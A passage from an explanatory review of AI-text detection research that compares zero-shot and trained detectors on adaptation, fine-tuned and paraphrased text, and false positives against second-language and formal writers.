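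θ ← θ − η × (gradient of the second loss, computed at θ′)

where η sets the size of the step. An exact calculation would also track how θ′ depends on θ, which requires second derivatives. The method, first-order MAML, leaves them out to save computation. Most of the network stays frozen, and only small LoRA matrices and the classification head change. For a new kind of text, the user supplies ten human and ten model examples and runs step 1 once.

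This raised the average TPR on unfamiliar MAGE collections from 58.8% to 62.5%, but it lowered the TPR on three of the ten. The TPR on answers to Reddit questions fell from 66% to 48%. Shen and colleagues also used the method to train on MAGE and test on HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers, where the average TPR fell from 89.6% to 86.0%.

On HC3, results were about the same with five, ten, twenty or fifty examples of each class, so Shen and colleagues attribute the results more to the starting point than to the examples. Since five was the smallest number they tried, the examples may contribute very little.

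Their other remedy combines the original detector with the adapted one:

combined score = *w* × p(original) + (1 − *w*) × p(adapted), with *w* = 2 × |p(original) − 0.5|

The more certain the original detector is, the more weight it gets. At p = 0.6 its weight is 0.2, and at p = 0.98 it is 0.96. This weighting can improve the ranking even though the original detector's main fault is overconfidence. Suppose the original detector scores a human text and a model text both at 0.98, while the adapted detector scores them at 0.2 and 0.9. The combined scores are 0.949 and 0.977, so the model text now ranks higher.

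The combination raised the average TPR to 69.0% on unfamiliar MAGE collections and to 92.1% on HC3. Shen and colleagues write that it improved on the original detector in all ten MAGE collections, which is true of AUROC, but their results show that TPR fell slightly on the Reddit answers. They chose the weighting rule that did best on MAGE of several they tried, so the MAGE gain may be a little inflated, and the smaller gain on HC3 is a useful check.

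However, the formula does not correct the original detector's confident mistakes. If that detector scores a human text at 0.95 or more, its score gets a weight of at least 0.9, so the combined score can't be lower than 0.855. A threshold of 0.5 would still flag all 3,019 of those human texts. Users also need to set a new threshold, which takes many more human texts than the ten needed for adaptation.

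Both remedies need labelled examples from the new setting. A teacher may have old essays that were certainly written by humans, but can only guess which model and prompt a student would use to generate an essay. The combination also takes twice the computation because it runs two detectors.

When more data from the new setting is available, simpler methods work well. On FAID's unfamiliar exam essays, ordinary further training on similar essays raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 72.7% to 91.5%. *MAGE* reports that resetting Longformer's threshold with 0.1% of the new setting's data let it recognise over 80% of texts on new topics from a new model.

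*Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tests ways to adapt a detector without new labels. In one method, a small encoder first learns both to classify texts and to fill in hidden words. When unlabelled texts arrive later, the program freezes the classification head and continues to train the encoder only on filling in hidden words. This lets the encoder adjust to new vocabulary and style, although the hidden-word task provides no information about who wrote the new texts.

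### Text from fine-tuned models

So far the source models have been general-purpose, but anyone can fine-tune a model on human writing and keep it private. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested how this affects detection on social media. They collected 11,000 human-written Twitter posts from before March 2022 on eleven contentious topics. GPT-4o summarised each post's topic and stance, and four models wrote new posts from the summaries. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on up to 2,000 unrelated human posts and repeated the exercise. Fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26 per model.

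The table compares the original models with the versions fine-tuned on 2,000 posts. RoBERTa had been trained on posts from the exact model it was tested against, and Binoculars used a threshold set on similar posts. GPTZero was used off the shelf. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Source model | RoBERTa, accuracy | RoBERTa, TPR at 1% FPR | Binoculars, accuracy | GPTZero, accuracy | GPTZero, TPR at 1% FPR |
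|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 100% | 65.0% | 94.5% | 86% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 71.6% | 13% | 49.1% | 49.4% | 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.7% | 100% | 75.8% | 97.1% | 95% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 74.1% | 14% | 54.5% | 49.9% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2% | 100% | 78.8% | 91.2% | 77% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 80.3% | 27% | 60.8% | 49.9% | 1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.0% | 99% | 72.8% | 82.2% | 48% |
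| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 83.8% | 40% | 55.9% | 49.8% | 1% |

GPTZero became no better than guessing, flagging 1% of human posts and 1% of machine posts. RoBERTa could still partly tell the posts apart, but only because it was trained on samples from the fine-tuned model, which a real defender would rarely have. When it was trained on the original GPT-4o's posts instead, its accuracy on the fine-tuned version was 50%.

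White-box access, where the source model is also the scoring model, did not reliably improve the zero-shot tests. On Llama 3 8B, the accuracy of the log-probability test fell from 92.8% to 65.3%, while that of Fast-DetectGPT rose slightly, from 69.2% to 72.0%. Fast-DetectGPT's accuracy fell on the smaller Llama.

Detection got worse when a close relative replaced the source model. Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on 800 posts and another on 2,000 from the same collection. On posts generated by the first copy, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.815 with that copy as the scorer, 0.720 with the original Llama and 0.690 with the second copy. RoBERTa's accuracy on those posts fell from 86.4% to 78.2% when it was trained on the second copy's output instead.

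Fine-tuning a model on human posts weakens both approaches because it moves the model's word choices towards those of people, which reduces the difference that any detector relies on. Some of that difference was superficial. The original GPT-4o's posts averaged 210 characters, against 140 for the human ones, and used emojis at about ten times the human rate. After fine-tuning, both figures were close to the human level. People also found the fine-tuned model's posts harder to spot, and their accuracy fell from 61.2% to 53.9%.

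Short posts give a detector little to work with, but detectors can also miss longer AI-generated text. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had models write literary excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts produced by ordinary prompting, and GPTZero flagged 91%. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, at a median cost of $81 per author, Pangram flagged 3% and GPTZero none. Neither detector flagged any human-written excerpts, so their thresholds were cautious, and lower ones might have caught more of the fine-tuned models' text.

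### Do zero-shot tests generalise better?

Mitchell and colleagues argued that zero-shot tests handle new topics and models better than trained detectors, since a method that isn't trained on any particular topic or model can't overfit to one. The best support comes from *WaveDetect* (2026), which presents a new detector based on fluctuations in token probabilities. On unfamiliar topics, RoBERTa and another trained detector, RADAR, had an average AUROC of about 0.42, worse than chance. Binoculars and two other detectors that the paper calls zero-shot held up better, although they did much worse on legal text than on other subjects.

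*MAGE* found the reverse. The table gives AUROCs, with DetectGPT using a scoring model other than the source.

| Test | Longformer (trained) | DetectGPT (zero-shot) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar topics and models | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| Unfamiliar topics | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Unfamiliar models | 0.95 | 0.60 |

DetectGPT did no worse on unfamiliar topics, since it hadn't trained on the familiar ones, but it was close to guessing on both. Longformer lost accuracy on unfamiliar topics but still ranked texts far better than DetectGPT. A method can therefore be stable under distribution shift without being more accurate. At the thresholds used, however, Longformer wrongly flagged 62% of human texts on unfamiliar topics, compared with 13% for DetectGPT, which flagged 34% of the model texts.

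The two papers differ in their detectors as well as their data. DetectGPT is weak without the source model, and Binoculars, which is usually much stronger in that situation, did not exist when the researchers built MAGE. The breadth of the training data probably matters too, because Longformer was trained on nine kinds of text and the output of dozens of models. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Mitchell and colleagues made. A good zero-shot test can beat a classifier on text very different from its training data, but a broadly trained classifier may still do better.

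Zero-shot detectors also depend on the text used to set their thresholds. On social-media posts generated by the original GPT-4o, Binoculars was 56.9% accurate with its published threshold and 65.0% accurate after Dawkins and colleagues reset it using similar posts.

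## Whose human writing is wrongly flagged, and why?

A detector with a low average false-positive rate can still wrongly flag some groups of writers far more often than others. A 2023 study of second-language English made this concern widely known. Later results are more mixed, and in some tests detectors wrongly flagged fluent, formal prose more often than learners' prose.

### The TOEFL essays

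In March 2023, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven public detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders (*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, 2023). The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and dated from 2020 or earlier, so ChatGPT could not have written them. The detectors were Originality.AI, Quill.org, Sapling, Crossplag, GPTZero, ZeroGPT and OpenAI's GPT-2 detector.

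On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had lower perplexity than the rest. Liang and colleagues suggest that second-language writers use a narrower vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their text more predictable.

To test this, they asked ChatGPT to improve the word choices in the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's. Perplexity rose and the average false-positive rate fell to 11.8%. When ChatGPT instead simplified the American essays, the rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%. The second result is weaker evidence because ChatGPT had rewritten those essays, so flagging them was partly correct. Emi (2025), in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*, makes this objection to counting model-edited text as human. The objection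 doesn't explain the first result, where ChatGPT's edits made flags rarer.

The two groups of essays differed in the writers' first language, but also in their ages, the task and the source. Liang and colleagues called the work a pilot study with small samples and noted that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2. They also compared abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference whose deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Authors based in non-English-speaking countries wrote abstracts with lower perplexity (p = 0.035), and the difference remained when the researchers compared papers with similar review ratings. This supports the proposed cause, although they didn't report how many of the abstracts a detector would flag.

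### Replies and larger tests

According to The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023), Quill.org and its partner CommonLit withdrew their detector that summer because they thought generative AI had become too sophisticated to detect. Liang and colleagues had not tested Turnitin's detector, and Turnitin replied that its training data included multilingual students.

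Turnitin later published its own test. Adamson, in *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners*, notes that the TOEFL essays were all under 150 words, too short for Turnitin to accept. He sampled up to 2,000 texts from each group of writers. According to Emi's summary, among texts of at least 300 words, the detector flagged 1.4% by second-language writers and 1.3% by native speakers. Even with 2,000 texts in each group, the test could have missed a true gap of half a percentage point. On texts of 150 to 300 words, the gap was larger and the false-positive rate was significantly above Turnitin's 1% target. Short length may therefore explain part of the 2023 result.

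Training data may also explain some of the bias. Yang Jiang of the testing company ETS and colleagues trained detectors on essays from the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. The detectors were almost 100% accurate, and Emi reports that they showed no bias against non-native speakers. He infers that including enough second-language writing in the training data reduces the bias. He reports that Pangram, his company's detector, flagged 8 of 25,021 second-language texts and none of the 91 TOEFL essays. GPTZero now reports flagging one of the 91 and marking another 6.6% as possible AI. Both vendors reported their own figures, and the TOEFL essays have been public since 2023, so developers have had time to fix errors on those texts.

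Isley and colleagues independently tested GPTZero on admissions essays and found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English exam. The applicants were applying to an American master's programme, so their English was probably better than that of many learners.

The largest independent test of student essays, *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025), ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by English learners. Ten of the detectors were significantly more likely to flag learners' essays after adjustment for the essay's length, its perplexity and the student's gender, race and economic status. The effect was usually small, and learner status accounted for at least 5% of what the statistical model explained for only four detectors.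 However, adjusting for perplexity may hide some of the effect, because Liang and colleagues proposed low perplexity as its cause.

More accurate detectors tended to be less biased. Learners' average score was 0.18 higher than other students' under one weak classifier, but only 0.001 higher under Desklib, the most accurate detector tested. Seven detectors flagged some groups of non-White learners significantly more often than other students, and only one flagged White learners significantly more often. But the data included about eight times as many non-White learners as White learners, so the significance test was much more likely to detect a difference for non-White learners.

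*Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) found that accuracy varied with English proficiency for all ten detectors it tested. Binoculars was 90% accurate for native speakers and 94% to 95% accurate for learners, and GLTR's score was 72% accurate for native speakers and 80% to 84% for learners. The 2023 finding pointed the other way, but it measured something different. In *Who Writes What*, every human essay was matched by twelve that language models had written while imitating a writer with the same background, so the accuracy figures depend mostly on how well the detectors caught these imitations. Only 73 of the 2,569 human writers were native speakers.

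Less is known about other groups. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes anecdotal reports that both people and detectors mistake autistic writers' style for that of AI.

### A signal that exists before training

Smirnov offers a general explanation for why trained detectors flag some human writers more than others. He argues that fine-tuning amplifies a signal the detector inherits from the pretrained encoder. He calls this signal typicality, meaning how predictable a text would be to a language model. Typicality helps a detector recognise text from models it has never seen, but it also makes polished human prose look machine-written.

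Smirnov's main detector is a fine-tuned ELECTRA, an encoder similar to BERT. It gave a median AI probability of 99.5% to formal essays by native English-speaking students and 10.5% to text that a language model had generated at a high temperature. He also reports that between 74% and 98% of the output of commercial models from 2025 had lower perplexity than the median professionally written text of the same length. A detector that treats predictable text as AI-generated will therefore tend to flag careful writers.

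To separate the inherited signal from what fine-tuning adds, Smirnov starts with an encoder that nobody has trained as a detector. He averages its representations of AI texts and of human texts, then subtracts the human average from the AI average. The difference defines an axis in the encoder's space. Suppose each representation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for AI and (1, 1) for humans. The axis would run along the first number, so a text at (2.5, 4) would have an inherited part of 2.5 and a remainder of 4. Real representations have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

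He then builds a second axis from human texts alone, running from less to more predictable. The two axes point in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.79 (1 would mean the same direction). This is why he calls the inherited signal "typicality".

On text from unfamiliar models, the inherited part of the fine-tuned detector had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.86 by itself, while the part that fine-tuning added had only 0.55 to 0.60. When Smirnov compared AI and human texts that the encoder represented as equally typical, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.58 on unfamiliar models but stayed at 0.99 on familiar text. Fine-tuning therefore does teach the detector other differences, but they mostly fail to carry over to new models.

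The encoder's typicality differs from ordinary perplexity. Matching the texts by perplexity under a separate language model lowered the AUROC only slightly, to 0.83. The inherited axis may therefore combine predictability with other stylistic features that tend to accompany it.

Smirnov also fitted a simple classifier, or probe, to the frozen encoder using about 25 labelled texts per class. The probe had an AUROC of 0.893 on unseen generators, compared with 0.831 for the detector fully fine-tuned on about 30,000 texts. With 50 texts per class, the probe reached 0.929. This comparison gives the probe an advantage, because its labelled examples came from the new setting and the full detector's training data did not. When both used the same training data, the fully fine-tuned detector did better. Adapting a detector can therefore take very few labels, but Smirnov acknowledges that a probe on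 a single encoder is fragile.

### Changing the text but not the author

Smirnov next changed how typical a text was while keeping its author the same, by raising the temperature at which a language model generated it. The detector's average score fell from 0.92 at low temperatures to 0.07 at high ones, and 86 of 100 samples it had previously caught now passed as human. In a separate test that varied both temperature and formality, typicality had 2.6 to 8.6 times as large an effect as formality, depending on the detector.

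Second, he corrected the grammar in essays by non-native writers without changing their content. This raised the detector's probability of AI by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times the increase for writing that was already fluent. Edits to clean *New York Times* articles had almost no effect, so editing alone does not explain the increase. The pattern holds only for coherent text. Text that is heavily corrupted or generated at very high temperatures is again flagged as AI.

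The grammar result is compatible with the 2023 study, where improving learners' English lowered their detector scores, because the two edits affect predictability in opposite ways. Correcting an error replaces a surprising word with an expected one, while asking ChatGPT for richer vocabulary replaces common words with rarer ones. Learners' vocabulary can make their writing unusually predictable, while their mistakes can have the opposite effect, so the overall score depends on the writer and the detector.

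Professional editing can make human writing more or less likely to be flagged, depending on the detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared 135,389 documents by second-language writers, mostly academic papers and admissions essays, before and after a native speaker edited them. Among documents from before ChatGPT, editing raised the share that Fast-DetectGPT flagged from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered the share that the MAGE classifier flagged from 16.7% to 7.6%.

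The overall false-positive rates in this study range from 100% for log-rank to 0.0% for Binoculars, but they are of little use for measuring bias because of how the cutoff was set. Park and colleagues converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. For log-rank, this flagged every text with a mean log-rank below 5.5 (a typical token rank of about 245), which includes almost all readable prose.

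The conversion listed for Binoculars treats higher ratios as more AI-like, whereas Hans and colleagues, who developed the detector, treat lower ratios as the sign of AI. Unless Park and colleagues inverted the ratio first, their 0.0% is not a false-positive rate for Binoculars as it was designed. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector needed no conversion and flagged 93.1% of the documents, but Li and Wan quote a rate of 6.6% for the same detector and cut-off on human texts from another benchmark. The difference in genre might explain some of this surprisingly large gap.

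### What predictability leaves out

If we knew how probable a text was as AI writing and as human writing, the best possible test would divide one by the other:

Λ(*x*) = p(*x* given AI) / p(*x* given human)

This is the likelihood ratio. At any chosen false-positive rate, no other test can catch more AI text. Here are two phrases with invented probabilities:

| Phrase | Probability given AI | Probability given human | Ratio |
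|---|---|---|---|
| "Please find attached the report" | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 800 | 0.8 |
| "The kettle sulked all morning" | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 10 |

The first phrase is far more predictable, but people use it slightly more often than the AI does, so it is weak evidence of a human author. Both rarely use the second phrase, but the AI is ten times as likely to use it. A detector that uses only predictability gets both phrases wrong. It approximates the top half of the ratio with the text's probability under some language model, but leaves out how often people would write the same thing.

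This omission affects formal prose most because its conventions make it predictable whoever writes it. Smirnov measured the effect by comparing formal and informal human writing. In the table, the AUROC is the probability that a random formal text gets a more AI-like score than a random informal one. If the score favored neither kind of writing, the AUROC would be 0.5.

| Score | AUROC, formal against informal human text |
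|---|---|
| Log-rank | 0.907 |
| GLTR top-1 (how often the actual word is the model's first choice) | 0.870 |
| Log-probability | 0.675 |
| Binoculars | 0.454 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.328 |

Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT don't measure how probable a text is as human writing either. But they compare its log-probability with an expected value that also rises in predictable passages, and this value is a rough substitute for the human probability missing from the ratio. When Smirnov gradually added such a correction to plain log-probability, the AUROC for separating formal from informal writing fell from 0.78 to 0.51, close to the chance level of 0.5.

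Of the two normalised scores, Binoculars is nearly free of the bias, but Fast-DetectGPT is biased in the other direction. Smirnov describes both as free of it. Fast-DetectGPT's 0.328 is about as far below 0.5 as log-probability's 0.675 is above it, so Fast-DetectGPT scores the informal writer as more machine-like in about two thirds of pairs. Whether informal writers would be flagged more often depends on the threshold.

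### Can a detector be both fair and general?

Smirnov concludes that a detector can't be fair to formal writers and also work on unfamiliar models, because both depend on typicality. He calls this a "no-go" result and supports it with a proof, a survey of existing detectors and several attempted remedies.

The proof concerns detectors whose decisions on human text depend only on typicality. Such a detector flags everything with a typicality above *t*. Choosing *t* to catch 90% of AI text also fixes the share of formal essays that are flagged, and rescaling the scores can't change that share. The argument is sound for these detectors, but it doesn't show that all detectors must work this way. Under Smirnov's own theory, a detector can avoid the problem by using other differences between human and AI text, and he acknowledges that he has no general proof that removing typicality must harm detection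 on new models.

The survey plots 56 public and commercial detectors by their fairness to formal writers and their AUROC on unfamiliar models. The two were strongly negatively correlated (−0.85), and no detector passed the cut-offs for both. One came very close, with an AUROC of 0.995 and a fairness score of 0.4955 against a cut-off of 0.5. The plot leaves out 20 detectors that did badly on both measures, which makes the trade-off look stronger.

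The attempted remedies fell into six families. One removes the typicality part of each representation after training:

*h* → *h* − ε × *s* × *d*

Here *h* is the representation, *d* is the typicality axis, *s* is the text's position along it, and ε sets how much to remove. At a 1% false-positive rate on *New York Times* articles, this change raised the share of AI text that one existing detector caught from zero to 90.4%. But it did not improve the ranking of texts from unfamiliar models, and on commercial models from 2025 it lowered the true-positive rate from 81.8% to 74.1%. Other remedies changed the training. Training the network to hide typicality reduced one detector's AUROC on other models from 0.76 to 0.16, and the detector still flagged more formal writing than before.

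How unfair a detector looks depends heavily on its threshold. The table shows what share of the same formal student essays the ELECTRA detector flagged under each of four rules.

| How the threshold was set | Formal essays flagged |
|---|---|
| Default setting | 70% |
| 1% false-positive rate on the reference human texts | 40% |
| Catches 90% of AI text like that in training | 5.5% |
| Catches 90% of AI text from unfamiliar models | 68% |

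The third rule flags few essays because familiar AI text scores so high that even a very strict threshold catches most of it. Unfamiliar AI text scores lower, so catching 90% of it requires a threshold low enough to flag most of the formal essays too. The no-go result applies mainly to this case, where both the models and the kind of writing are new. When the human and AI texts came from the same domain, catching 90% of the AI text meant flagging only 13% of formal writing.

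Smirnov's results for normalised scores count against the strongest form of his claim. He reports that Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT performed about as well on unfamiliar generators as his small probe, which had a higher AUROC than the fully fine-tuned detector. If so, Binoculars was nearly neutral towards formal writers and also ranked text from new models well. When he used a model trained on human writing to supply the missing half of the likelihood ratio, the AUROC for separating AI text from formal student essays rose from 0.805 to 0.907, so a fairer score was also better at this task.

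His best evidence for a trade-off is that, at the same low false-positive rate, Binoculars caught 15.9% of text from unfamiliar models, while a classifier trained on the encoder's representations caught 96.6%. Even if Binoculars treats formal writers fairly, it is of limited use when it misses this much AI text. David's thesis also found that Binoculars could rank texts well but catch very little at a strict threshold.

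The claim is weakest for detectors with large and varied human training sets. Smirnov trained his main detectors on the question answers in HC3, which are much less formal than student or academic writing. He found that adding a few dozen formal human texts corrected the bias of the frozen-encoder probe without worsening its performance on unfamiliar models, for all three encoders he tried. Using a larger model may also help. A fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters flagged 61% of *New York Times* articles by default, but 16% after he reset its threshold, and it still caught 90% of AI text at the new setting.

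Smirnov doesn't consider extra human examples a full solution, because reducing errors for one group can increase them for another. Adding labelled formal essays cut the share of such essays that ELECTRA flagged from 68% to 42%, but adding only labelled essays by English learners raised it to 72%. A developer would therefore need examples from every group whose writing the detector might check. Learners were otherwise easier to protect than formal native writers. With two of the three encoders, a classifier designed for fairness flagged at most 13% of learners' exam essays while catching 90% of AI text from unfamiliar models. With ELECTRA, it flagged 46% of the learners' essays.

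Collecting examples from many groups is difficult for a researcher but feasible for a company. Pangram's hard negative mining drew on millions of human documents. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 306 abstracts published between 2013 and 2015 in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither detector flagged any. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote new abstracts from the same articles, Pangram missed 2.6% and GPTZero missed 15.7%.

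Zero flags among 306 abstracts is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 1%. The detectors may also have trained on text from Gemini 3 Flash or a closely related model, in which case the test doesn't show how they would handle an unfamiliar one. The test does show that a detector can catch most fully AI-written academic prose without flagging much formal human writing. Smirnov's experiments explain why detectors with narrow training data often can't do this, but they don't establish that every detector must fail.

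## How do editing, paraphrase and shared authorship affect each approach?

Most of the results so far come from unedited text written by either a person or a model. In practice, people reword a chatbot's draft, run it through a paraphrasing tool, or ask a chatbot to improve something they wrote. Rewording makes model text harder to detect with either approach, though for different reasons. When a person and a model both contribute to a text, the question "human or model?" may have no correct answer.

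### Why rewording weakens both kinds of detector

Rewording a model's text replaces some of the likely words that give it a high zero-shot score. In the earlier soup example, a 200-token passage had a Fast-DetectGPT score of 3.1 because its writer chose the most likely of three words 70% of the time. If someone rewords a fifth of that passage and uses the three words equally often, the new words' log-probability is on average 0.44 below its expected value, while the original words' was 0.12 above it. The score drops to 0.3, close to the human average of 0. Real editors choose words more sensibly, so the example exaggerates the drop. But each changed word also alters the context for later words, which can make unchanged words look less likely too.

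A rewrite removes some of the cues a trained detector has learned, such as favourite phrases or sentence rhythms, and leaves others, perhaps including the order of the points. How much accuracy the detector loses depends on which cues it uses. Rewritten text is in effect text from a new source, and developers can train for it as they can for any other distribution shift.

### Measured losses

In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested twelve detectors on more than six million generated texts, covering eleven models, eight kinds of writing and eleven ways of altering a text. Many of the vendors and researchers behind such detectors claimed 99% accuracy, but the study found that alterations, unfamiliar models and changes in sampling easily made the detectors misclassify text.

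Masrour and colleagues at Pangram later ran model-written student essays through commercial rewriting tools. They compared two versions of their own detector, one of which they had trained on rewritten text. They also tested other detectors, including RADAR, a classifier trained against a paraphrasing model.

| Detector | TPR at 5% FPR, original essays | TPR at 5% FPR, rewritten essays | TPR at default threshold, rewritten essays | FPR at default threshold |
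|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 94% | 28% | 30% | 5.4% |
| GPTZero | 99.7% | 60% | 35% | 1.5% |
| RADAR | 3% | 5% | 79% | 51.9% |
| Pangram, no rewritten text in training | 100% | 96% | 73% | 0.3% |
| Pangram, rewritten text in training | 100% | 98% | 97% | 3.4% |

Binoculars lost about two thirds of its detections. RADAR appears robust at its default threshold only because it flags half of all texts, including half of the human essays.

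On two altered subsets of RAID, Binoculars caught 80% of paraphrased texts but only 44% of those with synonyms substituted, again at 5% FPR. A paraphrasing model picks words that are likely in context, so its output keeps some of the statistical signal. A substituted synonym often fits the context less well. The DetectRL results showed the same pattern. A version of Pangram's detector trained without rewritten text caught 92% of the paraphrased texts and 96% of those with synonyms substituted.

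Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of alterations in *Modeling the Attack*. They changed characters, words or whole sentences in American news texts written by people and by thirteen language models. The trained detectors in their comparison use ModernBERT, a recent encoder of the BERT family. The table gives AUROCs, with the TPR at 1% FPR in brackets.

| Detector | Unaltered | Characters changed | Words changed | Sentences changed |
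|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 0.921 (68%) | 0.534 (0.2%) | 0.455 (0.1%) | 0.396 (0%) |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.972 (81%) | 0.635 (9%) | 0.561 (1%) | 0.492 (0.1%) |
| Binoculars | 0.985 (86%) | 0.662 (14%) | 0.609 (7%) | 0.553 (0.5%) |
| ModernBERT, trained on altered text | – | 0.961 (59%) | 0.940 (53%) | 0.921 (49%) |
| ModernBERT with added comparison features | – | 0.992 (91%) | 0.988 (89%) | 0.974 (83%) |

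Here the zero-shot scores fell close to chance, and changes to whole sentences lowered them the most. That column mixes paraphrase with several other operations, which may be why the order of difficulty differs from the RAID result.

Teja and colleagues describe the 49% as a failure of ordinary training on altered text, but it is still far higher than any zero-shot result in the same column. ModernBERT caught 94% of unaltered texts before this training, but they never ran that version on the altered texts, so how much the training restored is unknown. The percentages are also rough because the test set, a tenth of the collection, held only about 109 human texts. At that size, a 1% FPR means one misclassified text.

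### What training on altered text costs

At the default threshold, training on rewritten text raised Pangram's detection of rewritten essays from 73% to 97%. It also raised the share of human-written essays wrongly flagged as AI (the false positive rate, or FPR) from 0.27% to 3.4%. When Masrour and colleagues set both versions to a 5% FPR, the version without this training was only two or three percentage points behind. Lowering that version's threshold may therefore achieve much of the same improvement. The paper doesn't include a comparison at 0.1% FPR, which would be more useful to a school.

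The choice of training examples affects the false positive rate (FPR). Rewritten text made up only 0.68% of the training data, so the researchers repeated it 18 times to give it more weight. They used only the rewriting tools with the most fluent output. Adding the cruder tools raised the FPR to 6%, perhaps because the network learned to associate clumsy writing with models. They also built a rewriting model to evade their own detector, which still caught 93% of its output at the default threshold. They suggest that a rewriting tool built on a language model leaves traces of that model in the text.

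Masrour and colleagues ran human essays as well as model-written ones through rewriting tools, so that the classifier would not learn to treat the tools' traces as a sign of AI text. When only the model-written essays were rewritten, detection fell slightly, from 98.3% to 96.8% at 5% FPR, and the FPR on ordinary human essays didn't rise. False positives from those traces would appear on human essays that had been rewritten with such a tool, but the paper reports no FPR for those.

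The same concern applies to the best detector in the ModernBERT comparison. It converts a passage to a standard form, correcting the kinds of errors that alterations introduce. It then measures how much the passage changed, using edit distance, shared vocabulary and similarity of meaning, and gives these measurements to the classifier along with the text. Teja and colleagues describe a training set for the ordinary version in which only the AI texts had alterations. If the enhanced version trained on the same data, a large correction would be a sign of AI text, and the detector could flag a person's writing because it contains many typing mistakes.

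### When "human or model" has no right answer

Researchers disagree on how to label a human essay that a chatbot has polished. Masrour and colleagues label a machine-rewritten human essay as human when they train their detector. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *C-HAT-BENCH*, count even a lightly polished human text as one a detector should flag. No detector can satisfy both rules, because the first depends on who composed the text and the second on whether a model had any part in it.

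Analyzing individual sentences or words instead of whole documents helps only partly. In *HACo-Det*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 11,200 human texts averaging about 3,900 words and had four language models paraphrase selected passages, usually several per document. Paraphrased passages made up about 36% of the text. The sentence-level labels attribute every sentence in a paraphrased passage to the model, while the word-level labels still count a word as human if it appeared in the original passage. If "The soup needs more salt" becomes "The soup could use more salt", only "could use" is labeled as the model's. Su and colleagues call this one of many possible definitions of authorship.

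The table gives F1 scores averaged over the human and model classes.

| Detector | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.433 | 0.497 |
| DeBERTa (trained) | 0.831 | 0.966 |
| SeqXGPT (trained) | 0.513 | 0.674 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.501 | 0.533 |
| Log-probability | 0.479 | 0.444 |
| DetectGPT | 0.375 | 0.459 |

The zero-shot scores all had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.51, which is no better than chance, largely because the units being scored were short. With the word habits in the soup example, a Fast-DetectGPT score of 3.1 for 200 tokens falls to about 1 for a 20-token sentence and 0.2 for a single token. DeBERTa can use the surrounding text when it labels a word, and it did better with longer stretches of context. But you can't tell from the finished sentence that "more" was in the draft and "could use" was not, which may be why DeBERTa's word-level score is lower.

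DeBERTa's sentence-level F1 stayed above 0.90 on kinds of writing and source models absent from its training data. The classifier did much worse when Su and colleagues tested it on a benchmark that mixes human and model text by a different procedure. Freezing the encoder and training only the classification head cut the sentence-level score from 0.966 to 0.597. The pretrained representation did well on whole documents but is evidently not enough for classifying sentences.

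Some products report what percentage of a document is AI-written, which may be easier than finding the exact sentences. A plausible percentage is no evidence that a detector has identified the right sentences. DeBERTa's estimate was off by 1.8 percentage points on average. DetectGPT's sentence-based estimate was off by only 10.7 points, although its AUROC for individual sentences was 0.501, about chance level.

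### Different kinds of collaboration

C-HAT-Bench, released in September 2026, distinguishes between forms of shared writing. Six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced about 240,000 variants of 5,000 Chinese texts written by people. In the reference condition, a model continues the first 30 tokens of a human text. In the others, models fill gaps in a human text, rewrite it, or write a new text from notes about it. The table gives AUROCs for two zero-shot and two trained detectors. SpecDetect measures how strongly token log-probabilities fluctuate along the text.

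| Condition | SpecDetect (zero-shot) | Binoculars (zero-shot) | BLOOMZ-3B (trained) | ReMoDetect (trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 0.895 | 0.874 | 0.979 | 0.833 |
| Model wrote the last 15–35% | 0.777 | 0.634 | 0.808 | 0.706 |
| Model wrote the last 50–75% | 0.851 | 0.770 | 0.817 | 0.798 |
| Light rewriting | 0.763 | 0.626 | 0.668 | 0.730 |
| Deep rewriting | 0.773 | 0.648 | 0.634 | 0.800 |
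| New text from the topic alone | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.998 | 0.879 |
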